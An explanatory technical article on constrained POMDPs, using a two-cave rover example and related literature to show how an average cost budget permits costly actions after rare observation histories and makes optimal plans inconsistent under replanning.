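# Unsafe actions on rare belief histories under expected-cost constraints in POMDPs

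## Hidden states, beliefs and an average cost budget

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions without seeing the state of its world. After each action, the agent receives an observation, often an unreliable one, and must use it to estimate the state. Karl Johan Åström described the framework in 1965. Engineers use POMDPs to plan for planetary rovers, self-driving vehicles and the maintenance of ageing structures.

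In most of these settings, the agent's actions can do harm as well as earn reward. A rover can wreck its wheels or drain its power, and a dialogue system can waste a caller's time. A constrained POMDP therefore measures such harm as a cost, separate from the reward, and limits it. Usually, the expected total cost, calculated before the agent has done or observed anything, must stay within a budget. A plan can meet this budget and still, after an unlucky run of observations, take an action that the agent by then expects to be very costly. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect or just what an average permits, and their disagreement centers on what exactly the budget averages over.

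### States, observations and beliefs

Formally, a POMDP is a tuple $(S, A, O, T, R, Z, \gamma, b_0)$. The notation here is that of Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a paper from the University of Colorado Boulder and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Its parts are:

- $S$, $A$ and $O$, the finite sets of states, actions and observations;
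- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $Z(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- $R(s,a)$, the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- $b_0$, the agent's initial belief, a probability distribution over the states.

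Lecture notes from MIT (2025) build the same model by adding observations and their probabilities to an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the state.

At each step, the agent picks an action, the state changes according to $T$, and the agent earns a reward and receives an observation with the probabilities in $Z$. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) emphasizes that there is no separate category of action for gathering information, since every action can both change the world and teach the agent something. For example, a robot that stops to ask a question arrives later, but if it drives on, it may discover a dead end by crashing into it.

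One observation may mislead, so a sensible choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The *history* at time $t$ is the sequence of actions and observations up to then, $h_t = (a_0, o_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$, and at the start it is empty. The *belief* is what the agent should make of its history: $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the current state is $s$, given $b_0$ and $h_t$. The agent does not have to go back over the whole record each time, because Bayes' rule carries the belief forward one step at a time:

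$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s', a, o)\, \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

Here $b$ is the belief before the action $a$ and the observation $o$, and $b'$ is the belief after them. The sum is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by $Z$ then gives more weight to states that make $o$ likely. The denominator is the numerator summed over all states $s'$, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

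Suppose a rover faces two caves and exactly one of them has a rocky floor. The rover starts with a probability of 0.5 that the rocks are in cave A. As it approaches, a sensor reports "rocky" or "not rocky" about cave A, and the report is right 80% of the time. The rocks stay where they are, so the prediction step changes nothing. If the report is "rocky", the case where cave A has rocks gets the weight $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and the case where it has none gets $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Dividing by their total gives

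$$P(\text{A rocky} \mid \text{"rocky"}) = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.1} = 0.8.$$

The denominator, 0.5, is the chance of getting the report "rocky", so the two reports are equally likely. After "not rocky", the same steps give a probability of 0.2.

Each history determines one belief, but different histories can lead to the same belief. If the sensor could take a second, independent reading, another "rocky" would raise the probability to about 0.94, while a "not rocky" would return it to 0.5, where the rover began. Two agents can therefore hold the same belief after quite different histories and with quite different accumulated costs. This difference in cost matters a great deal for rules that track the remaining budget, but not under a budget that applies only at the start.

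Only *reachable* histories count, meaning those that can occur from the initial belief. Bayes' rule does not define a belief for a history that has zero probability under the model. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) allows any belief for such a history, since no expected reward or cost from the start depends on it.

### Policies, rewards and costs

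A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. Its input may be the current belief or the whole history. A *deterministic* policy names one action for each input. A *randomized* policy names probabilities instead, and the agent in effect rolls a die. The standard measure of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

$$V_R^{\pi}(b_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right], \qquad r_t = \sum_{s} b_t(s)\, R(s, a_t).$$

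Here $r_t$ is the expected reward at step $t$, given the agent's belief at that step. The outer expectation averages over everything the agent may observe and do when it starts from $b_0$ and follows $\pi$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

Cost works the same way. A nonnegative cost function $C(s,a)$ assigns a cost to each action in each state. Averaging it over the belief $b$ gives $C(b,a)$, and the expected discounted sum of these costs under policy $\pi$, starting from belief $b_0$, is $V_C^{\pi}(b_0)$. Because of the discount, damage far in the future counts less than the same damage today.

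The rover shows what $C(b,a)$ measures. Driving over rocks costs 10 and driving over clear ground costs nothing. After the report "rocky", the expected cost of entering cave A is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8.$$

The 8 is the rover's expected cost given what it has observed. The actual cost of a trip is either 10 or 0, and the rover finds out which by driving in. A different report would have changed the expected cost, even with the same rocks on the ground.

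This kind of cost is an average over states. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) also allows costs that depend on the belief but can't be written as such an average. The simpler kind is enough for the rover.

The same sum can start from a later moment. $V_C^{\pi}(b_t)$ is the expected cost from time $t$ onward, given the history that has occurred, and a convenient name for it is the *conditional cost*. For a deterministic policy that takes action $a_t$ at belief $b_t$, it satisfies

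$$V_C^{\pi}(b_t) = C(b_t, a_t) + \gamma \sum_{o \in O} P(o \mid b_t, a_t)\, V_C^{\pi}(b_{t+1}),$$

where $b_{t+1}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule produces from $b_t$, $a_t$ and $o$. In words: pay the expected cost of this step, then average over what the agent might observe next and add the expected cost of carrying on from there. If the agent takes some other action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ only afterwards, the same formula with $a$ in place of $a_t$ gives a quantity with its own symbol, $Q_C^{\pi}(b_t, a)$. The reward version is $Q_R^{\pi}(b_t, a)$.

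### A budget that applies at the start

A constrained POMDP is a POMDP together with a cost function and a limit $\hat{c}$, the *starting budget*. The task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; V_R^{\pi}(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^{\pi}(b_0) \le \hat{c}.$$

A problem can have several kinds of cost, such as energy and wheel damage, each with its own budget. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (2023) states the problem in this general form. All the difficulties that matter here arise even with a single cost.

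If any policy can meet the budget, then an optimal one exists. *Finite-Time Guarantees* shows this by treating the history as the state. The agent cannot see the true state, but it always knows its past actions and observations, so the problem becomes fully observed. The new problem has infinitely many states, one for each possible history, but they are countable. Older theorems guarantee an optimal policy for discounted problems with countably many states, finitely many actions, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1.

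With a cost budget, the best policy may have to be random. An ordinary POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but Ho and colleagues point out that a cost budget removes this guarantee. Suppose the budget is 4 and the agent chooses once between an action with reward 10 and cost 8 and an action with no reward and no cost. The only deterministic policy within the budget earns nothing. Tossing a fair coin between the two actions earns 5 on average at an expected cost of exactly 4. This meets the budget because the budget limits only the expected cost, even though the actual cost is twice the budget half the time.

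That example has no hidden state. In a POMDP, even when the policy is deterministic, the expected cost averages over the hidden state and the observations that the agent will receive. In the recursive formula above, the term $C(b_t,a_t)$ averages over the states that the agent considers possible, and the sum over $o$ averages over what it may observe next. At the start, the rover knows neither where the rocks are nor what its sensor will report. Once it stands in front of the caves, it knows what the sensor reported but still does not know where the rocks are. The budget, however, still averages over the report that the rover did not receive as well as the one it did.

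The beliefs an agent can reach form a tree, with the initial belief at the root and a branch for every action and every observation. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* says that earlier work on constrained POMDPs imposes the cost limit at the root, and argues that such a limit is not enough to ensure safety. Beliefs further down the tree have no limit of their own, so the conditional cost at any of them can be anything, provided the average at the root is at most $\hat{c}$.

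### Two caves and a bypass

The rover's full problem, adapted from Ho and colleagues, has a budget of 5 and takes at most two decisions. At the start, the rover can drive around both caves on a bypass, which earns 10, costs 5 and ends the task. Or it can approach the caves, which earns and costs nothing but provides the sensor report. It must then choose one cave to go through. Cave A earns 12 whether or not there are rocks, and the other cave earns nothing.

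| Where the rover is | Action | Chance of rocks on the way | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Take the bypass | – | 10 | 5 |
| Start | Approach the caves | – | 0 | 0 |
| At the caves, after "rocky" | Enter cave A | 0.8 | 12 | 8 |
| At the caves, after "rocky" | Enter the other cave | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| At the caves, after "not rocky" | Enter cave A | 0.2 | 12 | 2 |
| At the caves, after "not rocky" | Enter the other cave | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |

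The discount factor is 1, so a cost at the second decision counts in full. The general definition requires $\gamma$ to be below 1 in order to keep infinite sums finite, but a task that ends after two decisions has no such problem. (For their experiments Ho and colleagues set the discount to $1 - e^{-14}$, which is less than one part in a million short of 1.)

The original tells slightly different versions of the story. The opening example has two tunnels, and the rover knows from the start that the second is free of rocks. The formal counterexample adds payoffs of 10 and 5 for the alternative at the start, a payoff of 12 for cave A, and a cost of 8 for cave A after a bad report. The appendix describes the version for the experiments, in which exactly one of two caves has rocks and the rover's sensor is 85% accurate. The table combines the counterexample's payoffs with an 80% accurate sensor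 and the appendix's rule about the rocks. That rule determines the cost of the other cave, because whenever cave A is probably rocky, the other is probably clear.

Now take the policy that approaches the caves and enters cave A whatever the sensor reports, which turns out to be the optimal one. Its expected cost, judged from the start, is

$$V_C(b_0) = 0 + 0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5,$$

so it just meets the budget. The 8 and the 2 are averages over where the rocks are. The 5 is an average of those averages, over the two reports.

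The expected cost of 5 also follows directly from the prior. Cave A has rocks with probability 0.5 before any report, and this policy ignores the sensor, so the expected cost is half of 10 regardless of the sensor's accuracy. The two conditional costs are 8.5 and 1.5 at 85% accuracy, and 10 and 0 with a perfect sensor. A better sensor moves them further apart, but their average, which is all the budget limits, stays at 5. With a perfect sensor, the rover would drive onto rocks that its sensor had correctly reported in half of all runs and still be within its budget.

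## How a policy within its average budget takes a dangerous action

With a budget of 5, the rover can afford to enter cave A whatever its sensor reports. A list of all five deterministic policies shows that it has no better plan:

| Policy | Cave after "rocky" | Cave after "not rocky" | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bypass | – | – | 10 | 5 |
| Always enter cave A | A | A | 12 | 5 |
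| Heed the sensor | Other | A | 6 | 2 |
| Defy the sensor | A | Other | 6 | 8 |
| Always enter the other cave | Other | Other | 0 | 5 |

Each figure in the last four rows is an average over the two reports. For example, heeding the sensor earns 0 after "rocky" and 12 after "not rocky", for an average of 6, and costs 2 in both cases.

Always entering cave A earns 12, the most any run of the task can earn, so no other policy, randomized or not, can do better. A budget of 5 is just large enough to allow this policy, so the rover does the same as it would without a cost limit.

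After "rocky", however, the optimal policy sends the rover into cave A at an expected cost of 8. The rover has incurred no cost so far, its budget is 5, and the other cave has an expected cost of 2.

Ho and colleagues call this behavior *stochastic self-destruction*. A policy shows it if, after some reachable history, its conditional cost exceeds the remaining budget even though another course of action would have stayed within it. If both caves were too costly, the rover would have no compliant option and the term would not apply. They write that the agent violates the constraint "intentionally". For a rover, this can only mean that the policy prescribes the action even though the rover's current belief already implies an expected cost of 8. If the rover replanned at this point with the same budget of 5, it would choose a different plan.

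Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a budget applied only at the start allows two kinds of offsetting. Low costs early in a run can offset high costs later in the same run, and low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. The rover's case involves only the second kind, because approaching the caves costs nothing and every later cost comes from a single decision. The problem can also occur without a hidden state. Gan and Mandal describe it for agents that see the state perfectly, where chance events in the world take the place of sensor reports.

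### Why the best policy may toss a coin

If the budget falls to 4, four of the five policies become too expensive. Heeding the sensor still qualifies, but it earns only 6 and leaves half of the budget unused. The rover can do better by ignoring the report "rocky" some of the time. Suppose it always enters cave A after "not rocky" and enters it with probability $q$ after "rocky". Then

$$V_R(b_0) = 0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 12q = 6 + 6q,$$

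$$V_C(b_0) = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times \big(8q + 2(1-q)\big) = 2 + 3q.$$

The expected cost reaches 4 at $q = 2/3$, where the expected reward is 10, the optimum for a budget of 4. After "rocky", the rover's expected cost is $\frac{2}{3} \cdot 8 + \frac{1}{3} \cdot 2 = 6$, which is less than before but still over the budget.

The rover tosses a coin because no deterministic policy worth using has an expected cost between 2, the cost of following the sensor, and 5, the cost of always entering cave A. By randomizing between these two policies, it can reach any expected cost in that range, and each extra unit of cost brings 2 more units of reward. The averages are the same whether the rover tosses the coin after hearing "rocky" or before setting out. If it tosses the coin before setting out, it always enters cave A in two-thirds of runs and follows the sensor in the rest. Ho and colleagues likewise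 describe optimal constrained policies as mixtures of policies that exceed the cost limit for a higher reward and policies that stay within it for a lower one. In their experiment on a larger tunnel problem, a policy from a near-optimal solver entered the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time after observing rocks in it, and took a safer tunnel the other 49%.

*Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, shows that optimal policies for constrained POMDPs can be random. This also makes the theory harder. A planner can no longer search only deterministic policies, as Khan and Subramanian (2023) point out in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*.

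Banning randomization prevents the dangerous action at some budgets but not others. At a budget of 4, the ban forces the rover to heed the sensor, which lowers its expected reward by 4 units. At a budget of 5, however, the best policy is deterministic and enters cave A after every "rocky" report. The same is true of any budget from 5 up to 8, where the conditional cost of 8 no longer exceeds the budget. Ho and colleagues conclude more generally from their own version of the example that restricting the agent to deterministic policies does not remove the behavior.

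Even at a budget of 4, the ban works only because the rover has so few observations. Suppose each report comes with a serial number that is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 and is unrelated to the rocks. After "rocky", a deterministic policy can now enter cave A when the number is 1 or 2 and the other cave when it is 3. This policy earns 10 at an expected cost of 4, the same as the random policy, but after "rocky" with the number 1, its conditional cost is the full 8. Real sensors supply plenty of irrelevant detail, and a planner can use any of it to vary its actions in the same way.

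How much the agent gains by randomizing depends on how far apart the costs of its deterministic policies are. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026), a preprint about choosing which medical tests to order, gives a bound of the form $\lambda^*(c_2 - c_1)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the achievable costs on either side of the budget and $\lambda^*$ is the extra reward per extra unit of cost between them. For the rover, the bound is $2 \times (5 - 2) = 6$. The actual gain is 4 at a budget of 4 and zero at a budget of 5, because a deterministic policy uses that budget exactly.

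Bingham uses the bound to compare an average budget with one that no single patient's tests may exceed, and calls the difference the randomization gap. The name is misleading, because a deterministic policy can also exploit an average budget. In one of the paper's examples, two tests each read 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the diagnosis equals the second reading if the first is 0, and is 0 otherwise. A doctor who runs the second test only when the first reads 0 always learns the diagnosis. If each test costs 1, the average cost is 1.5, although half of the patients need both tests, which cost 2. A limit of 1.5 on every patient would allow only one test, which provides about 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of information that the diagnosis contains. All of that difference comes from averaging over patients, because the doctor's policy is deterministic.

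### How rarity loosens the limit

The rover hears "rocky" half the time. When the bad history is rarer, the agent can afford a much higher cost after it. Let $p$ be the probability that the history occurs under the agent's policy, and let $c_{\text{rest}}$ be the average cost of the runs in which it does not. To keep things simple, suppose that there is no discounting and that no cost comes before the history. If the conditional cost after the history is $x$, the budget requires

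$$p\,x + (1-p)\,c_{\text{rest}} \le \hat{c}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \le \frac{\hat{c} - (1-p)\,c_{\text{rest}}}{p}.$$

For the rover with a budget of 5, $p$ is 0.5 and $c_{\text{rest}}$ is 2, so the limit is $(5 - 1)/0.5 = 8$, which equals the cost of entering cave A after "rocky".

Now take a budget of 1, ordinary runs that cost 0.5 and a history that occurs once in a hundred runs. The limit becomes

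$$\frac{1 - 0.99 \times 0.5}{0.01} = 50.5,$$

or about fifty times the budget. For a history that occurs once in a thousand runs, it is 500.5.

The same limit can be written as $c_{\text{rest}} + (\hat{c} - c_{\text{rest}})/p$, which makes the reason easier to see. Ordinary runs leave $\hat{c} - c_{\text{rest}}$ of the budget unused on average, and the agent can use all of this slack after the rare history. Halving $p$ doubles the extra cost this slack allows there. If ordinary runs use the whole budget, there is no slack, and the limit is $\hat{c}$ however rare the history is. If they cost more than $\hat{c}$ on average, the limit drops below $\hat{c}$, and the agent has to be more careful after this history than the budget alone suggests.

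Discounting multiplies a cost at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so it loosens the limit further for later dangers. Since costs are never negative, the highest cost the constraint allows after a history of probability $p$ at time $t$ is $\hat{c}/(p\gamma^t)$, which the agent can reach only if it incurs no other costs. With a budget of 1 and $p = 0.01$, this maximum is 100 without discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a history ten steps long, it is about 287.

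Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, made the same point with a lottery. In their example, a person wants to limit how often they are broke before retirement, and the limit on the expected share of time is 30%. Someone who does not win the lottery can buy a yacht, which would leave them broke 40% of the time, or not buy it. Someone who does win can squander the money or save it. The chance of winning is $\varepsilon$. Their formula for the effective limit implies that a non-winner without a yacht is broke 20% of the time, so the rarity bound gives a winner a limit of

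$$\frac{0.3 - (1-\varepsilon) \times 0.2}{\varepsilon} = 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Once $\varepsilon$ is below 1/8, this limit is above 1. A winner can't be broke more than 100% of the time, so the constraint no longer restricts winners. Chong and colleagues report that for $\varepsilon$ below 1/11 the optimal winner squanders the money. They stress that this happens because winning is so unlikely that whatever follows barely affects the average, not because of the prize. Their model uses long-run frequencies and a fully observable state, but the arithmetic is the same as for the rover.

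In the bound, $p$ has to be the total probability of all histories after which the agent accepts the danger, because those histories share the slack. Applying the bound to each history separately would overstate the cost the agent can incur, since every history in a long task is rare. With two equally likely observations per step, each sequence of 20 has a probability of about one in a million, but the agent can't incur a million times its budget after every sequence. In the example with a budget of 1, ten histories of probability 0.01 each have a total probability of 0.1, so the average conditional cost after them can be at most 5.5.

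### One price for every history

Being able to afford a dangerous action does not give the agent a reason to take it. The reason comes from how a constrained optimum trades reward against cost, and the standard tool for studying this is a *Lagrange multiplier*. This is a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as a price per unit of cost. In place of a hard budget, the agent pays the price and maximizes

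$$V_R^{\pi}(b_0) - \lambda\, V_C^{\pi}(b_0).$$

If the multiplier on cost is too low, the best policy exceeds the budget, and if it is too high, the best policy gives up reward to avoid costs that the budget allows. Khan and Subramanian prove that if costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, there is a single multiplier $\lambda^*$ at which the optimal constrained policy also maximizes expected reward minus $\lambda^*$ times expected cost. Their theorem covers teams of cooperating agents with incomplete information, of which a single agent is a special case. They also show that the optimal policy's expected cost equals the budget unless $\lambda^*$ is zero, a property called *complementary slackness*.

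This makes it possible to say when the optimal policy takes a dangerous action. Consider a history that occurs at time $t$ with probability $p$, and compare a dangerous action with a safe one. Let $\Delta R$ be the extra expected reward of the dangerous action from that point on, and $\Delta C$ its extra expected cost. Switching from safe to dangerous after this history, and changing nothing else, changes the agent's objective at the start by

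$$p\,\gamma^t\,(\Delta R - \lambda^*\,\Delta C).$$

The factor $p\gamma^t$ is positive, so it can shrink the change but not reverse its sign. The agent gains by taking the dangerous action whenever $\Delta R$ is greater than $\lambda^* \Delta C$. Neither the probability of the history nor the budget appears in this comparison, so an action whose conditional expected cost is fifty times the budget can still benefit the agent if its reward is high enough.

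At a budget of 4, the rover's price is 2. After "rocky", cave A offers 12 more reward than the other cave and costs 6 more, so at this price the extra cost exactly cancels the extra reward. The rover can therefore randomize between the caves without lowering its score, and the budget sets the probability at $q = 2/3$, the value that uses it up. After "not rocky", cave A offers more reward and costs less, so the rover chooses it. The bypass scores $10 - 2 \times 5 = 0$. Approaching the caves scores 2, the average of $-4$ after "rocky" and 8 after "not rocky", so the rover approaches. Adding back the price of the whole budget, $2 \times 4$, gives 10, the optimal reward found above. Since no policy scores above 2 at this price, none with an expected cost of 4 or less can earn more than 10.

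Chong and colleagues show that a single multiplier on cost also applies to every later decision in their setting. When their conditions for an optimal policy hold at the start, the policy's action at every state it can reach maximizes the same combination of reward and cost weighted by that multiplier. The learning algorithm in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* doesn't use the costs of individual histories to set the multiplier either. It alternates between improving the policy under the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier, which it raises if the policy's expected total cost from the start is over the budget and lowers otherwise. An action that is ruinous after one history in a thousand affects the adjustment only through its small share of that total.

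Bingham analyzes a rule for ordering medical tests that scores each remaining test by the information it should provide about the diagnosis, given the results so far, minus $\lambda$ times its cost. The price $\lambda$ is the same for every patient and after every result, and the score does not depend on the cost of the patient's earlier tests. Because Bingham wants a limit for each patient, the rule needs a separate check that excludes any test that would exceed what remains of that patient's budget.

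Rarity does still have an indirect effect, because the price itself depends on how much the whole policy spends. Suppose that the rover has a different prior and a different sensor, so that "rocky" arrives only one time in ten but still means an 80% chance of rocks, and "not rocky" still means 20%. The costs of 8 and 2 stay as they were. Always entering cave A now costs

$$0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.6$$

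on average. With a budget of 3, the original rover would enter cave A after "rocky" one time in three. The new one enters every time and still has budget to spare, so its price is zero. The trade after "rocky" is the same for both rovers, at 12 extra reward for 6 extra cost. The rarer warning has only made it cheaper, judged from the start, to accept the trade every time.

An agent may also refuse a dangerous action that fits within its average budget, but only if it has a better use for that budget. Suppose a larger task has a budget of 1, and other decisions use it up and set the Lagrange multiplier on cost at 2. After a history of probability 0.01, an action offers 60 extra reward for 40 extra cost. The agent declines, because 60 is less than $2 \times 40$. Without those competing uses, some of the budget would go unspent and, by complementary slackness, the multiplier would be zero. The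 agent would then take the action if the unspent budget covered its expected cost, even for one extra unit of reward.

### Solver errors, wrong costs and bad luck

Seeing a rover end up on the rocks isn't enough to tell whether the solver or the problem formulation is at fault. Ho and colleagues argue that stochastic self-destruction comes from the constrained POMDP formulation, not from the algorithms that solve it. The table of five policies supports this, since anyone can check it by hand without a solver. A better solver would only find the dangerous policy more reliably.

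Solvers also make mistakes, but these show up in the average cost. In the same tunnel problem, where the budget is 1, Ho and colleagues also ran their implementation of Kim and colleagues' algorithm. Its policies had a mean cost of about 1.6, which violates the constraint. An optimal policy never does this, even when it offsets a high cost on one history with a low cost on another.

The rover also doesn't misjudge how bad rocks are, since 10 is by assumption the correct cost of driving over them. If an engineer thinks that figure is too low and doubles it to 20, always entering cave A costs 10 on average and the rover takes the bypass instead. It does so only because the budget is now tighter relative to the damage. If the budget also doubles, to 10, the rover goes back to entering cave A after "rocky", at an expected cost of 16. A wrong cost function can cause dangerous behavior, but after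 it is corrected, the budget still limits only the average cost.

Bad luck is harder to tell apart from self-destruction, because any agent that can't fully observe the state will sometimes suffer it. After the observation "not rocky", cave A has an expected cost of 2, well within the budget of 5, so entering it is a sound decision even though one time in five the rover hits rocks there and incurs a cost of 10. Ho and colleagues accept such violations as a consequence of state uncertainty, and consider a rule that forbids them outright too conservative for POMDPs.

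If the rover always enters cave A, it hits rocks in half of all runs. In 40% of all runs, it hits them after its sensor has reported them, and in 10%, after the sensor has reported clear ground. In another 10%, it enters after a false report of rocks and comes out undamaged. An engineer who looked only at the damage would blame the policy for the collisions that followed a clear report and miss the undamaged runs in which the rover entered despite a report of rocks. To find the self-destructive decisions, the engineer has to compare the expected cost under the rover's belief at each choice with the budget remaining at that point.

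## Why the optimal plan changes when it is recomputed midway

Many agents plan, act, observe the result and plan again from the new belief, so they never have to work out in advance what to do after every possible history. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent loses nothing by working this way. But under a budget that applies only at the start, the new plan can contradict the old one, and an agent that switches to the new plan can earn less than it would have from an option it turned down at the beginning.

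### Why replanning is harmless without a budget

A problem has *optimal substructure* if its optimal solution contains optimal solutions to its subproblems. Ho and colleagues take this definition from an algorithms textbook by Cormen and co-authors, who add that the subproblems must be independent. In planning, each history defines a subproblem, which is to find the best way to continue from that history.

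*Bellman's principle of optimality* applies this idea to sequences of decisions. Whatever an agent does first, and whatever happens as a result, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the situation the agent is then in. *Time consistency* is the matching property for someone who replans. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) call a plan time consistent if the decision rules found at the start remain optimal for every problem the decision maker solves later. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), which is about investors, calls its definition "essentially a formalisation of Bellman's Principle of Optimality".

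In an ordinary POMDP, an optimal plan remains optimal when it is recomputed midway, as an exchange argument shows. Suppose an optimal policy reaches some history at time $t$ with probability $p > 0$, and a different continuation from there would earn $\delta > 0$ more. The agent could use that continuation after this one history and follow the optimal policy everywhere else, which would raise its expected reward from the start by $p\gamma^t\delta$. This contradicts the policy's optimality, so replanning cannot find a better continuation.

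The argument relies on the exchange having no effect on any other history, which no longer holds under a cost budget. If the better continuation also increases the cost by $\kappa$, the exchange adds $p\gamma^t\kappa$ to the expected cost measured from the start. Whether the policy then stays within the budget depends on its costs after all the other histories.

### The rover replans after "rocky"

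With a budget of 5, the rover's best plan is to approach the caves and enter cave A whatever the sensor reports, for an expected reward of 12. Suppose it sets out on this plan, receives the report "rocky", and then solves the same problem again from its new belief, with the same limit of 5 on expected cost. Cave A now has an expected cost of 8, so the rover takes the other cave, which costs 2 and earns nothing. After "not rocky", replanning confirms cave A. A rover that replans in this way averages

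$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 12 = 6,$$

which is less than the 10 it would have earned on the bypass. It turned down the bypass because it expected 12 from the caves, and then abandoned the half of the plan that made the caves worth 12.

Randomizing reduces the loss but does not remove it. After "rocky", the rover can enter cave A with probability 1/2, for an expected cost of exactly 5 and an expected reward of 6. Its average reward over both reports rises to 9, still below 10. Ho and colleagues point out that the bypass beats replanning in their version of the example, and they find similar losses in most of their benchmarks.

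The rover's first plan already accounted for a "rocky" report, the resulting belief of 0.8 and the expected cost of 8. At the start, however, that 8 was averaged with the cost of 2 after a "not rocky" report, giving 5. When the rover recomputes the plan after a "rocky" report, only the 8 counts.

One might try to repair this by keeping the original constraint. After "rocky", the rover would look for the best continuation that keeps the expected cost *from the start* within 5. If $x$ is the conditional cost after "rocky" and $y$ the conditional cost after "not rocky", this means

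$$0.5x + 0.5y \le 5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \le 10 - y.$$

If the plan enters cave A after "not rocky", $y = 2$ and the rover may spend 8 after "rocky". If the plan enters the other cave after "not rocky", $y = 8$ and the rover may spend only 2 after "rocky". The choice of cave after one report therefore depends on the choice after the other. Ho and colleagues conclude that the subproblems lack optimal substructure whether the planner keeps the constraint at the start or applies the full budget again at each history. A planner could also solve each subproblem using what the policy does everywhere else, but this is guaranteed to give the right answer only if the planner already has the optimal policy.

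A rover that sticks to its original plan earns 12 on average and drives into probable rocks half the time. A rover that knows it will replan takes the bypass, because it expects to earn 10 that way and only 6 otherwise, or 9 if it can randomize with a coin. A rover that expects to stick to its plan but then replans does worst. Chong and colleagues connect the problem to work in economics on people whose tastes change over time, such as Robert Strotz's study of inconsistent planning from the 1950s. The rover, whose tastes stay the same, changes its plan because it applies the limit to a different average when it replans.

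### Limits that become too strict or too loose

Operations researchers found the same inconsistency in problems without hidden states. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that when there is a limit on how often a process is expected to visit certain states, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle.

Chong and colleagues reproduce his example. A process starts at a state $x$. With probability 0.5 it moves into chain 1, a group of states that it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to a state $y$, where the agent makes its only decision. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, where the process earns \$10 per step. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, where it earns \$20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

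Judged from $x$, choosing $b$ gives an expected share of

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15,$$

which is over the limit, so the only feasible policy is to choose $a$. Had the process started at $y$, the share under $b$ would be 0.1, within the limit, and $b$ would be the better choice because it pays twice as much. An agent that reaches $y$ and replans with the original limit therefore switches to $b$. Over all runs, it then breaks the limit it had at the start. The rover lost reward by replanning, but this agent gains reward by overspending its budget.

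Here the averaging has the opposite effect from the one in the rover example. After "rocky", the rover can incur more cost because it might have received a better report. At $y$, the agent has to be more careful because it might have ended up in chain 1, although it can no longer get there. Chong and colleagues note that their example depends on having separate chains that the process cannot leave. Under a long-run average, time in one chain can never make up for time in another. The rover example doesn't require separate chains, because the task ends after one choice of cave.

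Haviv's abstract recommends *sample-path constraints*, which require the actual share of time in bad states to stay within the limit with probability one, instead of only on average. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had already compared the two kinds of limit, which are equivalent for some classes of problem but often allow different policies and have different optima. In Haviv's example, however, no policy satisfies a sample-path constraint, because half of all runs end in chain 1, where the share is 0.2 whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues instead suggest applying the limit only to chains 2 and 3, which the agent's decision at $y$ affects. Action $b$ is then optimal from both $x$ and $y$.

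Chong and colleagues' lottery example, which they call "squander or save", shows a limit becoming too loose instead of too strict. Chow and Pavone turn it into a problem with one decision after the draw, a winning probability of 0.1 and a limit of 0.3 on the overall chance of going broke:

| Result of the draw | Decision | Satisfaction | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win (probability 0.1) | Squander | 50 | 1 |
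| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose (probability 0.9) | Squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 0.2 |

Squandering after a loss would break the limit of 0.3 on the overall chance of going broke, because it contributes $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ by itself. Squandering only after a win keeps the overall chance to $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$ and gives an expected satisfaction of 14, compared with 12 for always saving. The best plan is therefore to squander only after a win. But a winner who replans with the same limit has to save, because squandering after a win leads to going broke for certain.

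### A limit under which the old plan stays optimal

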